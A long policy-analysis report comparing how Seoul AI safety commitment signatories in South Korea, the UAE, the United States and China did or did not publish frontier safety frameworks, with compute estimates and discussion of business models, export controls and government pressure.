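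On-device AI is "central" to Samsung's AI work, according to *[AI Leadership] ① Revolutionising Everyday Devices Using On-Device AI* (2024). A device's memory limits the size of the model it can run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone alongside other apps. A model with 500 billion would take up 250 gigabytes. Because a model stores what it has learned in its parameters, a small one generally has less of the specialised knowledge that a weapons threshold is meant to detect, and it is worse at long tasks such as planning a cyberattack. Small models also take little computation to train. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, about a 28th of the European threshold and less than a 250th of the Korean one.

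This reassurance has limits. Developers keep making small models more capable, often by training them on the output of large ones, and the compute figure for the small model may leave out most of the work that went into the large one. A model that runs without a server is also harder to supervise, because the company doesn't see the requests. Nor can a model's use be inferred from its size. *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026) reports that Naver's 4-billion-parameter model is for drones and tactical vehicles. Its risks depend much more on what the vehicle does than on the model's knowledge of biology.

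For Samsung's phones, though, the irrelevance argument is mostly right. The models most likely to reach a dangerous threshold come from Google and others, whose own frameworks should cover them. The argument is weaker for the larger Gauss models. They may well be far below the frontier too, but Samsung's framework is about on-device AI, so it leaves out the company's most capable models without explaining why.

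In August 2024, Naver described HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model and the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model (Naver, 2024). Publishing a frontier safety framework helps a company support such a claim. Samsung, by contrast, was selling phones, and a document about weapons and human disempowerment would not have helped it sell them.

### Naver's second framework

If the business-model explanation is right, Naver's framework should have changed when its business did, and something like this happened. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, is about services such as AI search and a shopping agent. Naver now sorts risks by whom they affect (users, the public or the wider ecosystem of AI services) and by what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment). The framework requires high-impact services in sensitive fields to have an assessment before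 launch and further evaluations afterwards.

Naver's new framework drops loss of control, the three-month reviews and the rule against deployment. Naver now calls the 2024 framework a "Beta" and doesn't say whether its old promises still apply. The new framework's category of harm to life could include a biological attack, but Naver doesn't mention one. Anyone who treats Samsung's document as a substitute should probably treat Naver's new one as a substitute too, even though the framework Naver published by the original deadline was better.

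Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, explained the overhaul at a forum in Seoul. He argued that the problem had grown from making one model safe to running services that combine several models and reach tens of millions of people (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). This is a reasonable concern, since a combination of models can fail in ways that none of them would alone. But Naver could have added rules for services while keeping its rules for models.

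Naver has also continued to build large models. A company representative said in October that it was still improving HyperCLOVA X and increasing its number of parameters. In September, the government chose a consortium led by Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud to develop a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*, 2026). Such a model can help attackers as well as defenders. Under the 2024 rules it would presumably have counted as special-purpose, so Naver would have had to limit it to authorised users or not deploy it. Naver's current framework doesn't require this, though the company may restrict access anyway. A shift towards services therefore explains the additions to Naver's framework better than the removals.

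Evaluation capacity explains even less. Naver set up a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026, but the framework it published four months later made fewer commitments on severe risks. Like xAI, Naver reduced its commitments at a time when its capacity should have increased.

The government may have had more influence here. Naver cites the AI Basic Act as one reason for the revision and takes its most sensitive category, "high-impact AI", directly from the law. That category covers fields such as energy, transport and finance. The law's rules for very powerful models apply only above a threshold that Naver probably doesn't reach. A company that organised its safety work around the Act would focus on services and could drop the frontier material without breaking any rule. If Naver did this, the law apparently had the unintended effect of weakening its framework on severe risks.

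### Two companies under one government

Naver and Samsung have the same home government, so that alone can't explain why Naver wrote about severe risks in 2024 and Samsung didn't in 2025. The two companies may have faced different pressures, though. Naver has competed for state support, both for the cybersecurity model and in the national AI project, from which the government eliminated it. Samsung led none of the project's teams and depends much less on the science ministry's approval of its language models. But the project began in June 2025, a year after Naver's first framework, so Naver can't have published the framework to win a place in the project unless it was planning very far ahead.

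The South Korean government could still have influenced both companies. Each had published something it called an AI safety framework by the Paris summit, whereas Mistral and Zhipu had published nothing. Arriving without a document may have been more embarrassing for companies whose government had hosted the signing. With only two companies, this could easily be a coincidence, and Britain, the other host, had no signatory of its own for comparison. If pressure from the host government did matter, it was enough to get a document from each company but not to make either write, or keep, thresholds for severe risks.

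## The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, like South Korea, has one signatory that published a framework for severe risks by the Paris deadline and one that did not. G42, a technology group that sells cloud computing and AI services, published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body that makes the Falcon language models, had not published one as of December 2025, according to METR, and doesn't appear to have done so since.

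The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and G42 are both in Abu Dhabi and have close ties to the Emirati state, so pressure from their home government doesn't easily explain why they differed on publishing a safety framework. Pressure from the US government might, because G42 needed large numbers of American chips and had an American shareholder, while TII needed far fewer chips and had no known American shareholder.

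### What G42 promised

G42's framework covers biological and cyber risks. As METR quotes it, a model reaches the biological threshold if it could help someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a weapon, or help design a new weapon with far greater potential for damage. It reaches the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 (2025) also announced thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but the company's summary of the framework lists autonomy only as a possible later addition.

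For each level of danger, G42 sets out safeguards for the released model and security for its weights, both on a scale from 1 to 4. G42 must restrict the model's release if it can't reach the required safeguards, and must stop developing the model's capabilities further if it can't reach the required security. At the lowest security level, it may release the weights openly.

G42 first tests its models on public and in-house benchmarks. If a G42 model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold for a dangerous capability, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. If these tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 does more thorough ones, using fine-tuning and other methods to get past refusals. It may test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which is sensible because a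 model can be better at refusing in English than in other languages.

G42 published its framework before it had put much of it into practice. It gave itself six months to set up governance and basic security, and another six for red-teaming and monitoring. But it already had more in place than Magic did. It named four executives, including a chief responsible AI officer and the general counsel, to a board that oversees the framework. It also launched a public leaderboard that compares models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, using tests from its subsidiary Inception. It promised an external review and a transparency report every year.

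### Could TII have done the same?

G42, which is based in the same city as TII, credits METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its framework. TII could have asked both groups for similar help, or copied G42's framework, which was available from February 2025.

Outsiders can't easily establish how many people work on Falcon or what TII spends on them, so they have to judge its capacity mostly by what it has built. In 2023 TII trained Falcon 180B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time. A team that can do that can certainly run public benchmarks. TII also has research centres for cryptography, secure systems and biotechnology, and its chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, used to lead the cryptography centre. Its biotechnologists may not be weapons experts, but they could help to choose a threshold or tell the Falcon team whom to ask.

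TII has done little public work on Falcon's safety compared with G42's work on its own models. It has attached an acceptable-use policy to its licences, but the policy can't prevent the harmful uses it forbids once someone has the weights. When TII launched three models in October 2026, the announcement carried by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) gave a score for understanding the Emirati dialect and compared the speech-recognition model with larger systems, but included no safety test results.

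The capacity explanation might still hold in a weaker form. G42 had responsible AI staff who would naturally have handled a promise to publish a framework, while TII may have had nobody to do so. But if so, TII failed to assign the work, which it could have fixed with one or two people.

### How large the Falcon models are

Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took:

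**6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP**

That is 38 percent of the European threshold and less than 4 percent of the Californian and Korean ones.

This estimate can be checked against the hardware used. TII used up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips at once, for about 7 million chip-hours in total. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the chips could have done about 7.9 × 10^24 operations at full speed. The estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 implies that they averaged about 48 percent of full speed, which is plausible for a well-run training job.

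TII's models since Falcon 180B have had far fewer parameters. Falcon 2, released a week before the Seoul summit, had 11 billion, and the largest model in the 2025 Falcon-H1 family had 34 billion. But TII trained the Falcon-H1 model on up to 18 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as for Falcon 180B. The compute used in TII's largest training runs therefore stayed roughly level, while the leading developers increased theirs greatly.

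TII's three newest models are smaller still, and probably none of them would reach any frontier threshold. Falcon-Emirati, from October 2026, has 7 billion parameters and specialises in the Emirati dialect of Arabic. A model of that size would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold. A speech-recognition model released with it has 1.6 billion parameters, and the third model extracts Arabic text from images and documents.

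Abu Dhabi is still pursuing larger open models, but other institutions are building them. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reports on K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The university never signed the Seoul commitments, so the Emirates could have a developer close to the frontier that neither signatory's promise covers.

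Being below the frontier doesn't explain why TII didn't publish a framework when G42 did. TII could reasonably say that its models are too weak to need one, but G42 could have said the same. G42's best-known model at the Paris deadline was Jais, an Arabic language model it developed with the university and the American chip company Cerebras. The largest public version had 70 billion parameters, well under half as many as Falcon 180B, and G42 had probably never trained a model with as much computation as TII had.

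### Two arms of one state

The Associated Press article *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024) reports that the country's powerful national security adviser oversees G42. TII is even closer to the state. It is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the Emirati president on research and technology.

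The Emirati government probably let each organisation decide for itself whether to publish a safety framework. G42 would probably not have published one if the government had opposed it. If the government had insisted on frameworks, TII should have been easier to persuade than G42, because the government runs it. Officials may also have found it awkward to press a government body over a promise made to foreign governments.

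Emirati officials publicly emphasise independence. At the October launch, Al Bannai said that having such capabilities at home gives the country real freedom to set its own priorities. This emphasis is compatible with publishing a framework, as G42 has done, but it gives TII no particular reason to write one.

### G42's American partners

G42 had been working to win American trust for months before it signed in Seoul. In late 2023 it announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* attributes the decision to American concerns that China could get access to advanced American technology through the company.

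In April 2024, five weeks before the Seoul summit, Microsoft (2024) announced that it was investing $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud.

The deal included the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract between the two companies. They drafted it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Smith later wrote on Microsoft's blog that it requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI, and customer identity checks. He also described consulting members of Congress from both parties and changing the agreement in response.

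G42 (2024) and Microsoft presented the agreement as a commitment to "world-leading standards in AI safety and security". This is the best evidence that a foreign partner wanted safety work from G42 before the Seoul promise. But "safety" and "responsible AI" can mean many things, from avoiding biased answers to testing for biological weapons risks. Without the text of the agreement, it is impossible to tell whether it required G42 to do anything like writing a framework for severe risks.

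Smith may also have influenced G42 through his seat on its board. Microsoft had signed the same commitments and published its own framework in the same month as G42. As a director, Smith could have asked G42's managers about progress on their framework, but nobody involved seems to have said publicly that he did.

### Did G42 publish to get chips?

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips and put the Emirates in a second tier of countries. The National (2025) reported complaints that the rule was unfair to American allies in that tier, and a source at Nvidia expected it to hold back even AI work far from the frontier. G42 published its framework three weeks after the rule came out. The timing looks suspicious because G42 then had a strong reason to appear to be a responsible recipient of chips.

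But the Paris deadline fell in the same week, which explains the date just as well. Eight other original signatories also published by the end of the summit, and none of them depended as heavily on American export licences. G42's stated reasons are the Seoul commitments and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from the first summit in the series. Its announcement lists Microsoft, Nvidia and three other American technology companies as partners but doesn't mention export licences. That omission proves little, because a company would rather attribute its framework to its principles than to its need for chips.

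Alan Estevez, who had overseen export controls under Biden, said the chip controls were all about impeding China's ability to build language models that could threaten the United States. A promise to test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen would not address that concern. G42's rules for protecting model weights from theft come closer, but METR found similar measures in eleven of the twelve frameworks it examined, so G42 would probably have included them whatever American officials wanted.

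The public conditions on later chip exports don't mention frameworks either. The Trump administration withdrew the January rule in May 2025. In November, after the two countries had agreed on an AI partnership, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement does not specify these requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public. They could conceivably include some of what G42 had promised in its framework, but Humain, a Saudi company that had not signed the Seoul commitments, received the same approval.

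Humain's approval shows that a Gulf company didn't need a Seoul framework to get the same number of chips on publicly the same terms. But G42 couldn't have known this in February, and it may have published its framework partly in the mistaken hope that doing so would bring better treatment.

The United States loosened its export rules much further in July 2026, when it stopped requiring licences for advanced AI chips for the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department gave reasons unrelated to the safety of G42's models, citing the Emirates' help against Iran, their trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment there. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* adds that officials probably also wanted to revive AI investments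 that infighting within the administration had stalled.

G42 still faces some pressure. According to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), the company has to become American within nine months, by around April 2027. After that, it will have less need to reassure Washington. If it wrote its framework mainly for that purpose, it might then let the annual reviews and transparency reports lapse. If it continues them, the reason is more likely to be customers or its own staff.

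### Did TII face the same dependence?

TII relied on American technology too. It trained Falcon 180B on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, and Amazon (2025) announced a collaboration in May 2025 to give customers easier access to Falcon models. Amazon had published its own safety framework three months earlier and could have asked TII about its lack of one.

But TII's position was less exposed than G42's in several ways:

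| | G42 | TII |
|---|---|---|
| Main American partner | Microsoft, a shareholder with a board seat | Amazon, a cloud supplier and distributor |
| Assurance agreement | Binding, written in consultation with both governments | None publicly known |
| Need for chips | Tens of thousands, for data centres in the Emirates | Enough to train its own models, partly through a rented cloud |
| American approvals | Named in the November 2025 authorisation and the July 2026 rule | Not named; the 2026 rule covers the Emirati government |

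Exporting chips to Abu Dhabi required a US licence, but renting an American company's chips over the internet generally did not. TII could therefore train a model on rented chips without US government approval. Small models also need few chips.

The two Abu Dhabi signatories therefore fit the idea that foreign dependence encourages a company to publish. G42, the more dependent of the two, published a framework, while the Technology Innovation Institute did not. The support is modest because this is a single pair and there is no direct evidence that any American official or executive asked G42 for a framework. G42's dependence also came from its business, since it needed so many chips to build data centres for other people to use. Those customers gave it another reason to publish.

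### Customers who want reassurance

G42 sells to banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments. It planned with Microsoft to extend its services across the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, agreed to move its data centre onto Microsoft's cloud with the help of Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary. Customers like these give a supplier sensitive data and tend to ask who is responsible when something goes wrong.

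A framework with a named board and yearly outside reviews helps to answer that question, although few banks worry about biological weapons. Core42 also uses security more generally as a selling point. Its chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) that the new export rules will make AI more secure. G42's framework probably cost little compared with the value of the contracts it might help to win.

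TII gives its models away. People who download Falcon don't sign a contract with TII or send it questions about risk management, so publishing a framework would gain it few users. It would also lose few, because TII's models are so far below any dangerous threshold that a framework would be very unlikely to block a release. G42's framework explicitly allows open release at the lowest security level.

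Aaraj did not seem to see a conflict between safety and openness. When TII signed the commitments, she called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to open-source models (Stickings, 2024, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*). As far as is publicly known, she has not explained why TII did not then publish a framework.

TII could use G42's method to write a short framework for a model like Falcon-Emirati. It would run the model on a few public biology and cybersecurity benchmarks and compare the scores with those of a stronger model that outside evaluators had already found to be below the danger thresholds. If Falcon-Emirati scored lower, TII could release it as it does now. Beyond that, the framework would only need to state the size or score at which TII would test a future model more thoroughly, and name the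 person who would decide how to respond to the results.

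## IBM, Inflection AI and Nvidia in the United States

IBM, Inflection AI and Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments but were not competing to build the largest models. IBM sells software, services and small language models to businesses. Inflection had just shifted from running a consumer chatbot to serving business customers. Nvidia makes most of its money from the chips that other developers train on. Of the three, only Nvidia published a safety framework. IBM published a summary of its governance practices. Inflection had issued a detailed safety policy before it signed but had published nothing new by December 2025.

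### IBM's summary

IBM released its response to the Seoul commitments, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), three days before the Paris summit opened. In it, IBM argues that its existing governance supports their "core objectives". It points to an October 2024 guide for users of Granite, its family of language models. The guide has four steps: preparing the data, training and aligning the model, evaluating it and screening it for vulnerabilities, and improving it from feedback. Much of the rest of the paper is a list of toolkits, university laboratories and alliances that IBM supports.

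IBM doesn't name any biological, chemical or cyber danger in the summary. It also doesn't set a level of capability at which it would act, or a condition for holding back a release. If testers found that a Granite model could help someone build a weapon, an outsider could not tell from the summary what IBM would do.

IBM gives no direct reason for leaving this out, but its general view of AI suggests one. It describes AI as a tool whose performance depends on how people develop, train, tune and use it. It has also argued, including before the US Senate in 2023, that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. On this view, the danger comes from how a bank or hospital, for example, uses a model, so a threshold based on the model's capabilities would focus on the wrong thing.

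IBM also argues that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their vulnerabilities. This is convincing for bias or a faulty filter, which IBM can correct in the next version, but less so for dangerous knowledge, because anyone can keep the old version.

IBM had little reason to expect dangerous knowledge in its own models. The largest general-purpose language model in the Granite 3.0 family, released in October 2024, had about 8 billion parameters, and IBM trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took:

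**6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP**

That is about a seventeenth of the European threshold. Small models suit IBM's customers in finance, telecommunications and healthcare, many of whom want to run a model cheaply on their own machines. These customers also tend to ask where the training data came from, and IBM advertises its transparency about Granite's data.

IBM signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, so it was willing to make commitments on AI to a public authority. But the Code's safety chapter probably doesn't cover models as small as Granite 3.0, so IBM was mainly committing to transparency and copyright measures close to what it already offered its customers.

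IBM's business model therefore explains the contents of its summary well, but it explains less well why IBM didn't add a page saying that Granite was too weak to pose a severe risk. A shortage of staff doesn't believably explain the omission either. IBM has a large research division, a joint AI laboratory with MIT and a technology ethics laboratory with the University of Notre Dame, and writing that page wouldn't have required a specialist in biological weapons.

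### What Inflection published before Bletchley

Inflection had come much closer to a safety framework than IBM, and earlier. Before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, British officials asked several leading developers for their policies in the nine areas listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). A ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament names seven companies that responded: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All of them except Inflection had a safety framework by the Paris deadline.

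In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), Inflection promised to scale up its models in phases, check their safety at each phase, and not launch any model that failed its internal evaluations. A safety team independent of the product side could delay a launch or scrap a feature, and it monitored for misuse around the clock. Inflection had also begun investigating whether its models posed biosecurity risks, and was extending its expert testing to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

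The policy lacked some of what the Seoul commitments later required. The launch standards it described covered harmful information, hateful conduct and explicit content, but it set no level of biological or cyber capability that would block a launch and no condition for stopping training. Still, it dealt with weapons more directly than Cohere's 2025 framework, which METR counts among published frameworks. Inflection could have revised the policy into a framework that trackers would accept. Reid Hoffman may have been thinking of this policy when he mentioned "our safety framework" in the Seoul announcement.

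Inflection's 2023 policy suited its ambitions at the time. That September, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expected the company to train models 100 times larger than the most advanced ones within 18 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations. That deadline would have fallen around March 2025, just after the Paris summit.

Inflection got fairly close to the frontier. It said that Inflection-2.5, released in March 2024, approached OpenAI's GPT-4 in performance with 40 percent of the training compute. The comparison surprised Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*, because he hadn't known that GPT-4's compute was public. OpenAI has not in fact published the figure, but outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would put Inflection-2.5 at roughly 8 × 10^24, a little below the European threshold.

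### The departure to Microsoft

Less than two weeks after that release, on 19 March 2024, Inflection announced in *The new Inflection* (2024) that two of its three founders, Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, were leaving to start an AI division at Microsoft. Inflection would focus on building custom models for commercial customers. Microsoft also licensed Inflection's technology.

Most of the staff left too. Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft's Inflection AI Staff Hiring* reports that Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), understood that Microsoft had hired "almost all of Inflection's team". The CMA treated the hiring and the related deals as a merger but found no realistic prospect that they would substantially reduce competition, according to a summary of its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*.

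Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months after this. The day before the signing, its new chief executive, Sean White, introduced heads of technology, operations and product and described a new focus on developers and businesses. In *Redefining the Future of AI*, White (2024) did not mention a head of safety, but claimed that Inflection's model was among the five most competent in the world.

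### A broken promise or a lapsed one?

Inflection signed after its staff had left and after it had announced its new business, so it knew roughly what kind of company would have to keep the promise. If it had signed in 2023 and then lost its staff, it could fairly have said that the promise no longer applied to anything.

One possible excuse is that Inflection AI's new managers saw the Seoul commitments as their predecessors' responsibility. Hoffman, a founder who had stayed on the board, spoke for the company in the British announcement, but White would have had to get the framework written. A later company press release described Inflection AI as "refounded" under White. If the new managers did see the commitments that way, they could have told the British government and asked to leave the list, but there is no public sign that they did.

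White's account also makes it hard to argue that frameworks had become irrelevant to Inflection. A month after the deadline, in Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), he ruled out joining the race to build systems with 500,000 or more graphics processors and called the race to artificial general intelligence a distraction. But he also counted Inflection among seven companies leading the development of frontier models, and said its newest models were "state-of-the-art" and had more parameters than its earlier ones. He may have been exaggerating for customers, but a company that calls itself a leading frontier developer can't easily claim that a promise about frontier models doesn't apply to it.

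On the public evidence, Inflection broke its promise. The capacity explanation fits Inflection better than it fits IBM or Mistral, because Microsoft hired nearly all of its staff, presumably including most of the people who had written and carried out the 2023 policy. But it doesn't explain why Inflection never replaced them to do this work. By October 2024 the company had rebuilt enough to release Inflection 3.0, a system for businesses, in partnership with Intel (White, 2024, *Introducing Inflection for Enterprise*).

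The new products would also have required a different policy. White told Tech Brew that some customers, such as a wealth management firm, could not let their data leave their own network. Inflection's safety team can't monitor for misuse around the clock on a customer's own network, so the company would have had to replace one of the main safeguards in its 2023 policy. Cohere had the same kind of customers and designed its framework for them.

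### Nvidia's framework for models it was not building

Nvidia had an even stronger reason than IBM to publish nothing. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) states that Nvidia has no frontier models under development, but still explains how the company would handle one. The current version applies from August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

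Their definition of a frontier model is narrower than the one in the Seoul commitments because it covers only models that exceed the most advanced ones. Read literally, it would exclude a model exactly as capable as the world's best.

The definition matters less than it might, because Nvidia's procedure starts by giving every model a risk score from 1 to 5. It scores the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy separately and takes the highest of the three. The score determines who has to approve the model:

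| Score | Example of capability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object detection | Engineers document the test results |
| 2 | Text generation | Engineers document the test results |
| 3 | Molecule discovery | Engineers document results and safeguards, with periodic reviews |
| 4 | A wide variety of distinct capabilities | Detailed assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Detailed assessment, approved by an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee |

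A frontier model would score 5. Nvidia can lower the score to 4 by testing the model under well-defined conditions and using technical restrictions to keep it within them. It can enforce those restrictions when it runs the model on its own computers, but not reliably once it has released the weights.

The detailed assessment then scores each hazard:

**Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

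Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other factors runs from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, strike faster or are harder to detect or predict. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

This formula is seriously flawed for severe risks because it doesn't include the number of people harmed. A sudden, permanent fault in one warehouse robot could score as high as an engineered pandemic if the two were equally likely and equally hard to foresee. The formula makes more sense for comparing faults within an ordinary product.

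Nvidia's worked example is about disinformation. In it, blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output reduce the risk score from 49 to 5. But no combination of the listed values gives 49, since the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. The mistake does little harm because the example is only a template, but the example probably doesn't come from the assessment of a real model.

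Nvidia also lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as possible systemic risks, and plans to test models against extreme but plausible scenarios. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia will at first give only essential staff access to its weights. It also refers to ways of pausing development "when necessary", but does not state what would make a pause necessary. As a last resort, it may consider withdrawing or deleting a model, though it acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download the model.

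### Does Nvidia undercut the business-model explanation?

Like Cohere, Nvidia published a framework even though frontier thresholds seemed irrelevant to its current products. IBM closely resembles Nvidia. Both are large, wealthy American companies that sell to businesses and release model weights openly, and neither was building a frontier model when it responded to the Seoul commitments. If irrelevance were enough to prevent publication, Nvidia would have been expected to publish something like IBM's summary instead of a framework.

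IBM's and Nvidia's documents differ less than their classification suggests. Nvidia named some catastrophic dangers, described a hypothetical frontier model and assigned a committee to approve it. METR found no capability thresholds in Nvidia's document. IBM could have added similar passages with very little work, so the contrast may reflect only how each company's staff interpreted the assignment.

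Nvidia also chose to sign only days before the deadline, when it could see what other companies had published. It may already have had a draft. If so, its case is weaker evidence of what makes compliance difficult than that of a company that signed nine months earlier.

Nvidia's case counts less against the version of the explanation in which a framework would hurt sales. Its open models help create demand for its chips, and it promised nothing that would clearly stop it from releasing one. If it had banned the open release of dangerous models, as METR's example framework does, its willingness to publish a framework would be stronger evidence against the idea that open-weight developers avoid frameworks for commercial reasons.

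Nvidia's business has since moved closer to the frontier. In March 2026, it formed a coalition to develop "open, frontier-level foundation models", with Mistral among the first members (Nvidia, 2026). On 1 December, it announced Nemotron 4 Super, an open model for business agents that it plans to release in early 2027 and advertises as having "frontier accuracy". If Nvidia scores the model 5, its procedure requires a detailed assessment and committee approval. Nvidia stores the relevant risk data in its published model cards, so outsiders should be able to see some of the results.

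Much of Nvidia's newer safety work is for customers. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes guidance that Nvidia and Microsoft published in October on the risks to businesses of using open-weight models, with evaluations to measure those risks. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, used further training to make Nemotron models safer in four of the risk areas. This work could help Nvidia write a better framework, but a customer's test of whether a model is safe to deploy doesn't establish when Nvidia should refuse to release one.

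### Washington before and after January 2025

All three companies had also made safety promises to their own government. President Joe Biden's administration relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Inflection signed on in July 2023, and IBM and Nvidia followed that September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to keep their commitments. Scores ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Much like the British and South Korean governments in Seoul, the White House had created no mechanism to monitor the companies.

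IBM, Inflection and Nvidia all scored zero on their promise to secure model weights, but so did Meta and Cohere, which published frameworks on time. A zero on that promise therefore doesn't distinguish the companies that published on time from those that didn't.

Biden also issued an executive order in October 2023 that directed officials to require developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to submit reports, including their safety test results. It did not require them to publish a framework. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later ordered a review of the policies made under it. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

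The approaching deadline evidently mattered more than the change of president. Any discouraging effect of that change should have appeared among the six American companies that signed in May 2024 without a framework: Amazon, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None published one during Biden's last eight months in office, but Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all did so within about three weeks of Trump's return, while xAI released a draft and IBM its summary.

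This is weaker evidence about government pressure than it looks, because the companies had probably written most of their documents before the inauguration. They had only three weeks afterward to abandon their plans, and nobody in the new administration had publicly asked them to. Nvidia's decision to sign is slightly better evidence, because it joined a safety pledge 18 days after Trump revoked Biden's order, when staying out would have done it little harm. However, it may have agreed to sign earlier.

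The change of administration could have had more effect after the summit, when IBM still had no thresholds and Inflection had no framework. A government that cared about the promises might have asked both for more. But there is no public sign that Biden's officials pressed either company about Seoul in the eight months before Trump took office, so there may have been no pressure for him to remove. xAI's missed deadline that May could also reflect a more relaxed government, but it could equally reflect xAI's reluctance to be bound.

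Legal deadlines seem to have had more influence than either president's view of voluntary promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance dates approached, according to the Future of Life Institute. California's law probably puts no such pressure on IBM or Inflection. IBM's known models are far too small to reach the law's compute threshold, and Inflection probably falls short on revenue as well.

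## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China

China has three signatories, more than any country except the United States, and none of them is known to have published a safety framework. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have opposed frameworks, which weakens what would otherwise look like the best case for the home-state explanation. The government asked its developers for other safety work, and a laboratory it backs has published its own framework.

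Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the Seoul summit, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI signed nine months later, just before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026. The information on MiniMax and 01.AI dates from December 2025, so either could have published one since.

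### What the three companies promised at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI under their registered names, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is an industry group guided by China's industry ministry. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted the text. In July 2025, CAICT and several partners released an expanded version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international AI safety discussions.

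Singer argues that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the December text, which sometimes uses identical language. But the Chinese texts omit most of what makes a safety framework:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | China, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company defines | As in December 2024 |
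| If a model crosses a limit | A set process, which can end in not developing or deploying the model | No rule | No rule |
| Publication | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no set document or date | As in December 2024 |
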